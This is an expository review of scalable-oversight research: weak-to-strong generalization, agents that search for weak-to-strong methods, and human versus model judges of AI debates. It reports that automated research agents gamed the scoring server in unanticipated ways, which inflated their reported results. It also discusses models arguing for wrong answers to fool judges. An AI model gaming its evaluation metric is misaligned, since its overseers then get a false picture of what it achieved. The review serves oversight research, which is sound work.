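On some tasks, though, larger models do not always score higher. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Qwen3 models had to write out a complete path through a spatial puzzle. The 14B model solved 12.6% of the puzzles, but the 32B model solved only 5.2%, fewer than the 4B model. The likely cause was badly formatted answers. When the software offered only valid moves, one step at a time, accuracy rose with each increase in model size.

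The newer Qwen3.5 family has a similar problem. *S0 Tuning* (2026) reports a starting accuracy of 48.8% for the 4B model and 32.1% for the 9B model, because the test prevented step-by-step reasoning, which hurt the larger model more. Yes-or-no classification also prevents written reasoning, so the same reversal could occur in a weak-to-strong experiment. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found larger models doing worse than smaller ones in the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families too.

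An experimenter therefore can't choose the supervisor and student by parameter count alone, and should use the strong-ceiling run to check that the larger model is better at the task.

Gemma is less useful than Qwen3 for studying the effect of model size. Gemma 2 has three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), which give three pairs and a range of less than 14-fold. Qwen3's 53-fold range allows a cleaner experiment, but in *CroissantMiner*, its 32B model scored well below frontier systems, though far above the 4B model. Companies with their own large model families therefore still have an advantage in studies that need a frontier student.

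### Whether recovery follows a trend

In studies within these families, better supervisors produced better students. Zhou and colleagues found this with models of 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters on eight kinds of task, including mathematics and planning. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models trained to pick the less harmful of two replies. It also reports that with longer training, students' performance fell back towards that of their supervisors, as OpenAI had seen when the gap between supervisor and student was large.

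The effect of model size on the gain is less clear. Zhou and colleagues saw larger gains over the supervisor among smaller models. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which tests a different training method, reports larger improvements for larger students and for pairs closer in size. For example, a 7B student improved more when supervised by another 7B model than by a 1.5B one.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a larger gain from a wider gap, which seems to point the other way, but its gap is between two supervisors. The method subtracts a weaker model's predictions from a stronger one's and trains the student on the difference. With Qwen3 4B as the stronger supervisor and an 8B student, mathematics accuracy rose by 6.0 points when the weaker supervisor was the 0.6B model and by 4.7 points when it was the 1.7B model. This result concerns how to build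 the training signal and leaves open how strong a student a single weak supervisor can improve.

The number of weak labels also matters. The theory in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* predicts that an intermediate number gives the best results. Two teams could therefore test the same models with different amounts of data and report different trends.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* looks at the similarity of the two models' errors instead of their sizes. Its measure compares how often they agree with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree:

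similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full version of this measure uses the models' probabilities instead of their final answers.

The study paired four supervisors of up to about 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, mostly from different families, on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks. Students gained more when their errors were less similar to the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models, so similarity explained about an eighth of the remaining variation.

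For a given task, similarity varied little between model pairs. The result is therefore better evidence about which tasks suit weak-to-strong training than about which models to pair. It also gives little support to the concern that pairing models from different developers inflates the gain.

That worry has some basis, because related models tend to fail in related ways. *CritICL* (2026) ranked the kinds of mistake by frequency and found nearly the same order for weak and strong models of the same family, with a correlation of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama. But two models can make the same kinds of mistake on entirely different questions, and similarity in the weak-to-strong study depends on the individual questions.

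The averages in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* imply a PGR of roughly 0.46 for small open models. Students started at 75.1% accuracy, their supervisors scored 79.2%, the trained students reached 82.5% and the strong ceiling was 86.3%. GPT-4 typically reached a similar PGR, about 0.5, on language tasks with a GPT-2-level supervisor, but the gap between those two models was much larger.

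This estimate probably makes weak-to-strong training look better than it is. The team dropped three other supervisors, including Qwen2.5 0.5B, after finding that their labels made some students worse than before training. EleutherAI's supervisor was an earlier model of the same size as Qwen2.5 0.5B. As with OpenAI's chess results, PGR can be positive even when a student gets worse, so EleutherAI's 21 positive values don't rule this out.

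The strong ceiling is also lower than it could be. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the trained students were right 42.2% of the time. When both were wrong, the students were right about 12% of the time, roughly what random variation between training runs would produce. This difference is the study's evidence that some of the gain comes from the supervisor's own knowledge.

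### Predicting the gain

Theory offers a different predictor, called misfit, which is how far the student still disagrees with the weak labels after training on them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Error and misfit are both averages of squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

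The proof is geometric. It treats the functions that the student could learn as a region that contains the true answers but not the supervisor's. Training on the weak labels takes the student to the point in the region nearest to the supervisor. If the region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, then by a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from supervisor to student and from student to truth.

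The convexity condition holds when training changes only a final linear layer, but not generally for full fine-tuning. The student must also have enough data and be able to at least approximately represent the true answers. One of the error terms for limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving that term takes sixteen times as many labels.

Ordinary classification has a weaker guarantee. Yao, Yang and colleagues prove that the student's error can be higher or lower than the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. So a student that copies its supervisor almost perfectly can't do much better than it, but one that disagrees a lot may do much better or much worse.

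Misfit is easy to measure on small models, and it can be measured without correct answers, as would be necessary when supervising superhuman systems. But researchers can measure it only after training the student, and they do need correct answers to confirm that the student is able to learn them. They can calculate the similarity measure before training, but they need each model's accuracy to do so. Both measurements apply only to one pair of models on one task, so a team that moves from an 8B student to a much larger one has to measure again.

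## A method found on small models and tried on a production model

Few teams can repeat a small-model experiment on a much larger model, because they have no such model to train. Anthropic can, because it develops the Claude models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for weak-to-strong methods on two small open-weight models, then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model.

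### The two models and the three tasks

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the student could do much better than the supervisor, which left a gap to recover, and the supervisor did better than chance, so its labels carried some information. Both models were also small enough that a fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

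A real performance gap between supervisor and ceiling can be surprisingly hard to find. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3 1.7B to supervise Qwen3 8B on six datasets of human preferences. The paper's figures imply that supervisor and ceiling were about 3.5 percentage points apart on one dataset and less than a tenth of a point apart on another. On the second, the confidence loss had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of more than 15, which is meaningless because PGR is calculated by dividing by that tiny gap.

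A much weaker supervisor from an older generation of Qwen avoids this problem, but the two models then differ in more than size. They had different pretraining, and only the supervisor had been through chat training. These differences make the pair poor for measuring the effect of model size, though it is still good for comparing methods.

All three tasks have two possible answers. In the chat task, the model decides which of two replies people preferred. In the math task, it decides whether a solution is correct, and in the coding task, whether a program is correct. Each task has some test examples like the training data and some from a different or harder source. For chat, the training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the different or harder test examples came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

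### Two researchers and nine agents

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task:

- plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, as in the work by Burns and colleagues
- fine-tuning only on labels that the supervisor was confident about
- drawing out the student's own answers without using any labels
- training the student by reinforcement learning to write critiques that help the supervisor

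The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23.

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace. They proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and sent the predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. They could read one another's findings on a shared forum and reuse one another's code. They could also build on the researchers' versions of existing methods. After 800 cumulative agent-hours over less than five days, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. Model calls and computing cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

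Human labour for the baseline may have cost nearly as much as the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid researchers $150 an hour for a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), and at that rate the labour would have cost $16,800. On this estimate, Anthropic got about seven times as many hours of work from the agents for a similar sum.

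The comparison favours the agents, though, because the researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. The $18,000 also excludes the human work of building the tasks, which Wen and colleagues describe as substantial.

Weak-to-strong training suits agents unusually well because a single number measures success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 in model credits to work on each of two open-ended questions from unpublished papers. The agents handled all the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both of the agents' write-ups.

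The PGR of 0.97 is probably too high as well. Agents could submit predictions an unlimited number of times, so the score is the best of many attempts on the same test examples. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set. Agents also gamed the scoring in ways the researchers had not predicted, so the agents' methods need testing on fresh data.

A little human guidance made a large difference. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each example gets. In a second run without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, many of them forms of self-training. According to Anthropic's summary, they still reached almost three times the researchers' PGR, but this was well short of the 0.97 reached with the directions.

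### What the agents came up with

Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods in detail. These are their results on the chat task:

| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe and evolutionary search | Gives more weight to labels that match a signal inside the student, then adjusts the student to answer more consistently | 0.93 |
| Statistical label estimate | Estimates how often the supervisor is wrong and corrects its labels | 0.78 |
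| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's internal representations | 0.75 |
| Two-stage curriculum | Trains on the supervisor's most confident labels first, then on all of them at a lower learning rate | 0.68 |
| Learnability weighting | Softens the labels on examples where the student's loss barely falls during training | 0.62 |

The curriculum is the simplest. It trains for two passes on the more confident half of the labels, then three passes on the full set at half the learning rate. Even so, its PGR is about three times the best the researchers got from existing methods.

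The method at the top of the table takes far more compute. It starts with a simple classifier that takes the student's internal values as input and learns, without labels, to reverse its answer when the two replies swap places. Examples on which this classifier agrees with the supervisor get more weight in fine-tuning. After one pass, the program makes small random changes to the student's added parameters and moves towards those that make the student's answers more confident and more consistent when the replies swap places.

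The program repeats all this with 16 seeds, discards the most extreme predictions and averages the rest. PGR doesn't account for the extra compute, which would be expensive with a production model. Averaging several models also tends to improve accuracy by itself, so unless the strong ceiling was an average too, some of the 0.93 may come from averaging rather than from better use of weak labels.

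### Transfer to mathematics and code

Wen and colleagues next applied two of the ideas from the chat task to mathematics and code, using the same pair of models. They allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to change the methods.

The leading idea worked on both mathematics and code, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Even the lower figure was about double that of the best method the researchers tuned. The second idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before any fine-tuning, which were much less accurate on code.

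A team could check for this problem before paying for any training by prompting the student on a few questions with known answers. If the untrained student does badly, a method that relies on its predictions is a poor choice. These tests can't show whether either idea works at another scale, because the models stayed the same.

### How the label-correction method works

For the production trial, the team used the statistical label estimate, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. This method treats the true label as unknown and the supervisor's label as an unreliable report of it. To estimate the true label, it combines the supervisor's report with the student's own prediction:

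1. The program asks the untrained student which of two replies is better, A or B, and records the margin, log P(A) − log P(B). It repeats the question in different wordings and with the replies in both orders. Three wordings give six margins.
2. It describes each example by the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether student and supervisor agree.
3. It uses these features to estimate how often the supervisor picks A when A is better, and how often it picks A when B is better. The estimates differ between examples, since the supervisor may be reliable on some kinds and unreliable on others. No correct labels are needed, because the program looks for the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
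4. It combines the two sources using Bayes' rule:

   P(A is better | weak label) ∝ P(weak label | A is better) × P(A is better | margins)

5. It fine-tunes the student on these probabilities, after sharpening the confident ones and softening the rest. The trained student's predictions then help it estimate the error rates and labels again. The cycle runs twice.

Statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation–maximisation. Once training is over, the student answers questions without any of this machinery.

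Suppose the supervisor picks B on some example. For examples of this kind, it picks B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. If the student's margins give A an 80% chance of being better, the corrected probability for A is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.70

The student therefore trains towards A, even though the supervisor's label is B. If the margins gave A only a 52% chance, the same calculation would give 0.38, and the student would train towards B.

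The method can reverse a reasonably reliable supervisor's label only when the untrained student has a clear preference. When the margins are close to zero, the corrected labels are little more than softened weak labels, and the training is close to plain fine-tuning.

Small margins also make the supervisor's error rates harder to estimate. The weak labels show how often the supervisor picks each reply, but not how often it is wrong. Estimating that requires a second source of information, and the only one here is the student.

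### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied the method to chat-helpfulness preferences, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training infrastructure. Their best configuration raised the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The base model's margins on the production comparisons were too small for the method to correct the labels usefully.

They report the gain in points and not as a PGR, which makes it hard to compare with the 0.78.

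They attribute this to a failure to elicit the model's knowledge. They had asked it only for a one-token choice between A and B, and did not try letting it reason first or scoring the replies by the probabilities it gave to longer continuations. This explanation is plausible, since Claude Sonnet 4 is far more capable than Qwen3-4B-Base and can presumably judge better which reply is more helpful.

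The production comparisons may also be harder. If two replies are almost equally good, a small margin is correct, and a better prompt won't widen it much. This would fit OpenAI's poor results on ChatGPT preference data, both with and without the confidence loss.

The trial can't separate these explanations because the model, the data and the training system all changed at once. Running the method on the production data with the two Qwen models would show how much of the difference comes from the data. Running it on HelpSteer with Claude Sonnet 4 would show how much comes from the model.

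The production trial also tested only one method, and not the best one. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. Neither account reports a production trial of the idea that did best on chat and also transferred to mathematics and code. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the agents' methods in general.

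Wen and colleagues warn that ideas may fail to transfer in either direction between small and large models. In their search, most ideas involving reinforcement learning or in-context learning failed because the small models weren't capable enough, and the same ideas might work on larger ones. A search on small models can therefore reject good methods as well as select bad ones. A method that depends on a strong model's untrained predictions may also fail on a small model. By that reasoning, the label-correction method should have worked better on Claude Sonnet 4. The trial suggests that a more capable student is not enough if its knowledge doesn't show up in the margins.

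*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports a reversal of this kind in image classifiers. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 points in a network with 5.8 million parameters but raised it by 0.77 points in one with 22 million. The larger network was also trained on a harder dataset with 100 classes, so size may not be the cause. The agent running the experiments had carried over the old settings and rechecked them only after a person told it to.

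### Later work on larger models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the agents' methods on a larger pair of models. According to *Allspark* (2026), other recent weak-to-strong methods often transfer a change that the weak model learned in training to the strong model, instead of having the strong model copy the weak model's answers.

Compute and labour are unlikely to be the main obstacles to a modest repeat. Wen and colleagues released the code, the datasets, the baseline methods and a sandbox for testing new methods. Training a 14-billion-parameter student takes 3.5 times as much compute as training the 4-billion-parameter one, so a two-hour run would take seven hours on the same hardware, if the model fits in memory. Testing the five published methods would take far fewer runs than searching for new ones, although the 16-seed method would account for most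 of those runs.

Le and colleagues used the most similar data. They trained students with 8 billion parameters on several preference datasets, including HelpSteer3, but used existing methods and one of their own. With plain fine-tuning on HelpSteer3, a Llama student with a 1-billion-parameter supervisor recovered 32% of the performance gap. The Qwen3 student scored 3.1 points below its supervisor.

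They also tested each student on preference datasets it had not trained on. Under plain fine-tuning, students were on average about 1 point below the ceiling on their own dataset and 6.4 points below it on the others. Weak supervision accounted for 1.15 of those 6.4 points, and most of the rest would have remained even with correct labels. A penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model's internal values cut the 1.15 points to 0.23. The penalty lengthened training by about 14%, from 3.6 minutes to 4.1 in one typical run.

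That is a different kind of transfer from the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, where the team retrained on the new data. But it shows that changing the dataset can cause a large drop even when the models stay the same.

The follow-up by Chen and colleagues is more encouraging about model size, although it did not use weak-to-strong training. Agents looked for ways to train ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), out of models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Public benchmarks were used to score the results. For all ten faults, the selected method still helped on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These increases in size are small, and some of the larger models came from other families.

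Chen and colleagues had the agents improve three to five benchmarks at once for each fault. With only one benchmark, the results did not generalise. The earlier weak-to-strong agents had optimised for the chat task alone, and Wen and colleagues recommend using several datasets in future searches. Someone still has to decide whether the chosen datasets are representative enough. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) include judging how far results generalise beyond the experiment among the crucial tasks that people still mostly do themselves. They argue that human judgement on such questions can be systematically wrong.

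Anthropic has also tried searching for a method directly on a large model. It had Claude Sonnet 5 devise training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. Anthropic's account of the follow-up reports that the agent closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score in 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, compared with 72% for the released model. Claude Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than Claude Opus 4.8. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the follow-up paper, gives them scores of 156 and 158 on a general index of capability. Searching on the large model avoids having to transfer a method from small ones, but every attempt requires training the large model, which only its developer can do.

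## Debates judged by people, and whether model judges can replace them

Weak-to-strong experiments can run without human judges, but debate is meant to help people judge. The most direct test of debate is therefore to pay people to read debates and count how often they pick the right answer. Such tests are slow, and most are small.

### How many judgments a comparison needs

The earlier estimate of about 350 judgments per condition for telling 60% accuracy from 70% comes from this formula, in which n is the number of judgments in each condition:

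n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the 0.65 is the average of the two accuracies. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small differences take many more judgments to detect. Distinguishing 60% from 65% takes about 1,470 judgments per condition. Distinguishing 78% from 88% takes only about 220, because the difference is larger and accuracies closer to 100% vary less.

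The formula treats every judgment as independent. If a few people judge the same few questions, the team needs more judgments, because one odd question or one careless judge affects many of them. Asking each person before and after the debate usually reduces the number needed, because the team can compare each person's two answers.

### Short written debates

Human judgments can be cheap if the task is short. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers, paid about $21 an hour, read the stories and argued for one answer to each question, right or wrong, with up to three quotations.

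The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each judgment, they had 90 seconds to search the story and read one argument for each answer. Workers earned 15 cents per judgment, plus 40 cents if it was right, so a worker with 65% accuracy earned an average of 41 cents per judgment, or $16.40 an hour. At that rate, 356 judgments cost $146. Each question received nine judgments, three in each of three conditions. The arguments cost about $1.80 each, so a pair cost roughly as much as those nine judgments.

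Judges who could only search the story were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised this to between 72% and 74%. Adding the arguments as well lowered it to between 68% and 72%. The released data contain 1,472 pairs of arguments, which makes about 4,400 judgments per condition, so debate's failure to help is not due to a small sample.

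Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a second round, in which each side could reply to the other, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). This did not help judges either, although replies may be what makes debate useful. They chose judges more carefully this time, hiring 32 of 144 applicants and keeping the 16 who did best in a pilot, and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time, and the difference was not significant.

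The judges' pay also affected the result. A new bonus scheme made it worthwhile for judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Under this scheme, they gave wrong answers 13.7% of the time without the arguments and 13.3% with them, so the slight harm from the arguments disappeared, but judges abstained about one time in five.

In both experiments, the judges could search the story, so they could base their decisions on the text instead of the arguments. A supervisor of a much stronger system may have no such evidence to search.

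### Students in place of strong models

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge altogether. They also used people instead of strong models as debaters, because they wanted the best debaters available. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging. Debaters could write up to 750 characters a round, including up to 250 of verified quotation from the story. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to end the debate.

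Judges received an hourly wage whatever their results, but they competed on a leaderboard with this score:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × extra rounds

A judge who stops immediately and gives a probability of 50% scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in student debates and −1.24 when they questioned a student consultant. With the penalty for extra rounds included, judges would have scored higher on average by stopping immediately at 50% than by questioning the consultant.

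Judges were right in 84% of 154 student debates and 74% of 96 student consultancies (p = 0.04). An experiment needs about 260 sessions per condition to detect a true difference of that size with 80% power, so this one had only about an even chance of detecting it. Significant results from experiments with so little power tend to overstate the true difference. The conditions also overlapped only partly in time, since debates began in February 2023 and the team didn't devise consultancy until June. The difference was still just significant after adjustment for who was judging (p = 0.049).

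When GPT-4 argued in place of the students, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. Debate can protect a judge from a skilled liar, but GPT-4 was not skilled at defending wrong answers. As a consultant, it fooled the judge in only 13% of such cases, compared with 40% for students. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the right answer than when it defended the wrong one, perhaps because a clumsy lie is easier to recognise than an honest argument.

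The 413 sessions took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results. They also used up questions quickly, because each person could judge only one question per story. After following one debate, a judge knows too much about the story to judge another. Michael and colleagues expect this limit to be harder to meet in other subjects, where judges become familiar with the topic as they work.

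Judges varied widely in skill. The two best made no mistakes in the 36 student debates they judged, and every judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. A third of the wrong verdicts on debates came from judges who stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. A study with few judges or inexperienced debaters could therefore mistake their weaknesses for weaknesses of debate itself.

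### The same debates before people and models

By early 2024, models argued well enough to replace the students. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo, with best-of-16 sampling for persuasiveness, to debate QuALITY questions. The judge again could not see the story. Both people and models acted as judges:

| What the judge had | People | Model judge |
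|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 human judges through Pareto, an annotation company, and kept 21 after a trial. They selected judges for their agreement with other judges and the quality of their written explanations, so selection did not require the correct answers. Five weeks of practice and adjustment followed, then four weeks of testing.

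Judging took more than 1,000 hours for 6,476 judgments, or a little over nine minutes each. Only 953 of the judgments, about 15%, belonged to the final test. At that ratio, a study with 356 test judgments would need about 2,400 judgments in total, which would take 370 hours. At $20 an hour, this would cost about $7,500 per condition, some fifty times the price of 356 judgments that take 90 seconds each. Much of the practice is a fixed cost, so a larger study would cost less per judgment. A 70-billion-parameter model could read a 900-word transcript in about half a second on the chip assumed in the earlier estimates.

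The model judge put the three conditions in the same order as people did, so a team that wanted to know only whether debate beats consultancy on this task could have found out without paying human judges. But it would have got the size of the advantage wrong. Debate beat consultancy by 10 points with people and by 22 with the model, mainly because the model was so poor at resisting consultants, a weakness that makes any protocol with an opposing voice look good. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says the model judge sided with the consultant in about 90% of consultancies.

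Khan and colleagues also used model judges to run a tournament between 20 debaters of different skill, which would have been too expensive with human judges. The judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. If this holds for people, training models to win debates should make the verdicts more accurate. But the human test used only the strongest debaters, so the evidence for the trend comes only from model judges.

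The student experiment offers some human evidence in the same direction. Replacing GPT-4 with students raised accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate but lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Neither change is significant by itself.

Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the accuracy of human judges but made model judges less accurate. A designer who relied on model judges would have concluded that questioning reduces accuracy.

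### When the debaters cannot lie convincingly

In a hidden-passage task, the judge lacks one document. Someone supervising a stronger system may also lack skills, so the New York University group tested a wider gap between judges and debaters in 2024. Judges who could not program had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. Models argued for each output, and the judges could use a search engine.

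Five judges from Khan and colleagues' study took part in two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. With ten debates, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 14 points, so the pilots could test the set-up but not measure the effect of debate. The set-up failed on easy questions because the models could not argue competently for a wrong answer. One consultant, pressed to explain why a function would count a sentence that plainly did not qualify, appealed to a metaphorical reading of the code. The set-up failed on harder questions because the models defending the right answer also made too many mistakes.

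The researchers then dropped the project in that form. They did not count the result as evidence against debate, because judges did so well in consultancy that there was little deception for debate to correct. Any human study can usefully check for this, since an experiment in which the consultant rarely fools anyone does not yet test the problem debate is meant to solve. Training a model to argue for false answers might have fixed this, but it would have required a model the researchers could retrain and much more work.

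### Claims about which people already have opinions

Stories have the advantage that judges begin with no view, but real supervisors often have one, and it may be wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change and had them judge factual claims on those subjects. Debate led to 4 to 10% higher accuracy than consultancy. Judges with mainstream beliefs improved by up to 15.2% on COVID-19 claims, and sceptical judges who had started out wrong improved by 4.7%.

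Detecting an advantage at the low end of that range takes well over 1,000 independent judgments per condition, according to the formula above. The result is most reliable where the advantage was near 10%.

In a second study, Rahman and colleagues replaced the human judges with models. The humans were right 70.1% of the time, ordinary models 69.8%, and models instructed to adopt human-like personas 78.5%. On these figures, a model could replace a person with no loss of accuracy, but the two might still be wrong about different claims. If so, a debater trained to exploit the model's mistakes would learn little about exploiting a person's, and safeguards that protect one judge would not protect the other.

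### People and models asked before and after

The most detailed comparison so far is from October 2026. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides for three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words. Neither side had a hidden text to quote from. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate or questioned one consultant, then chose again.

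The participants came from Prolific, a recruitment site for research, and earned between £10.40 and £19.63 an hour on average, depending on the condition. About 690 took part, and the researchers kept 507 responses after exclusions and balancing. At that rate of loss, a team that needs 356 usable judgments has to recruit about 485 people.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen changed their answers from wrong to right, and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

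The table shows how the model judges did on the same material. For the last two columns, the researchers used the model's instructions to plant a true belief about the general topic in half the judges and a false one in the other half.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Before, with planted beliefs | After, with planted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
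| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 53.1% | 51.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 44.2% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 63.1% | 43.8% |

Without planted beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. All three small open-weight models got worse, though only Gemma's decline was significant. The paper's title concludes that people correct their judgments through debate but weaker models do not. There are several reasons to accept only part of this conclusion.

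**People and models started at very different levels of accuracy.** The models probably knew many of the facts from pretraining. Gemini 3 Flash began at 92.9%, so it could gain only about seven points, while people could gain nearly 59. The ranking changes if gains are measured by the share of errors removed. People made 28% fewer errors after the debate, GPT-5.2 37% fewer and Gemini 3 Flash 43% fewer, although the Gemini figure rests on only six corrected answers. People started low partly because the researchers deliberately balanced the sample so that about half held a false belief about the general topic.

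**Planted beliefs even out the models' starting points but are artificial.** The instructions told each model to answer from an assigned point of view, but to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that did not change its view may only have been following the first half of the instruction. The planted beliefs were also more rigid than people's real ones. Before the debate, a model's answer on the specific question agreed with its planted general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained a significant 10 points and GPT-4o a significant 7.

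**The human gain is probably smaller than 16 points.** Two further groups read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. One group of 127 rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, and one of 105 rose from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither gain was significant after correction. When these groups are combined with the 92 people behind the 16-point gain, accuracy across all 324 rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points with a standard error of just under 3. The benefit to people therefore looks real, but it is about the size of Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain with planted beliefs. The group of 92 started with unusually low accuracy, which left them more room to improve.

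**The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is limited.** Final accuracy was 57.6% in the debate group and 48.8% in the consultancy group, a difference of 9 points with a standard error of nearly 8. The difference in improvement is stronger evidence, because the debate group improved by 19 points more than the consultancy group, with a standard error of about 9. This is some evidence that the opposing voice mattered, and not just the extra reading, but a group of 80 to 90 people is too small to say how much.

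**Gemma's fall in accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5% is mostly an effect of order.** Each debate appeared twice, once with the true side first and once with the false side first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama's figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. With the true side first, debate improved Llama's accuracy and lowered Gemma's by less than five points. Claude Sonnet 4, tested with planted beliefs, showed no significant effect of order. Gemma's fall is evidence that it is unfit to judge debates in this format, but little evidence of whether the arguments would mislead a model that could weigh them properly.

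The model evidence is also narrower than it looks from the number of decisions. All of the more than 75,000 model decisions concern the same 100 pairs of statements, which the researchers wrote themselves and did not have experts check. Running another judge over the same debates adds evidence about that judge, but not about new kinds of question.

Debate helped people on questions they knew little about, but it did not reliably help models. Small models could do much worse after reading a debate than before.

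In the study by Carro and colleagues, participants with a false general belief improved more (from 20.0% to 44.4%) than those with a true one (from 61.7% to 70.2%). In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, people with mainstream beliefs gained most. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar technologies, so their participants had less reason to defend what they believed. A model with a planted belief might behave like either kind of person, or neither, and only a comparison with people can show which.

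### What a model judge can stand in for

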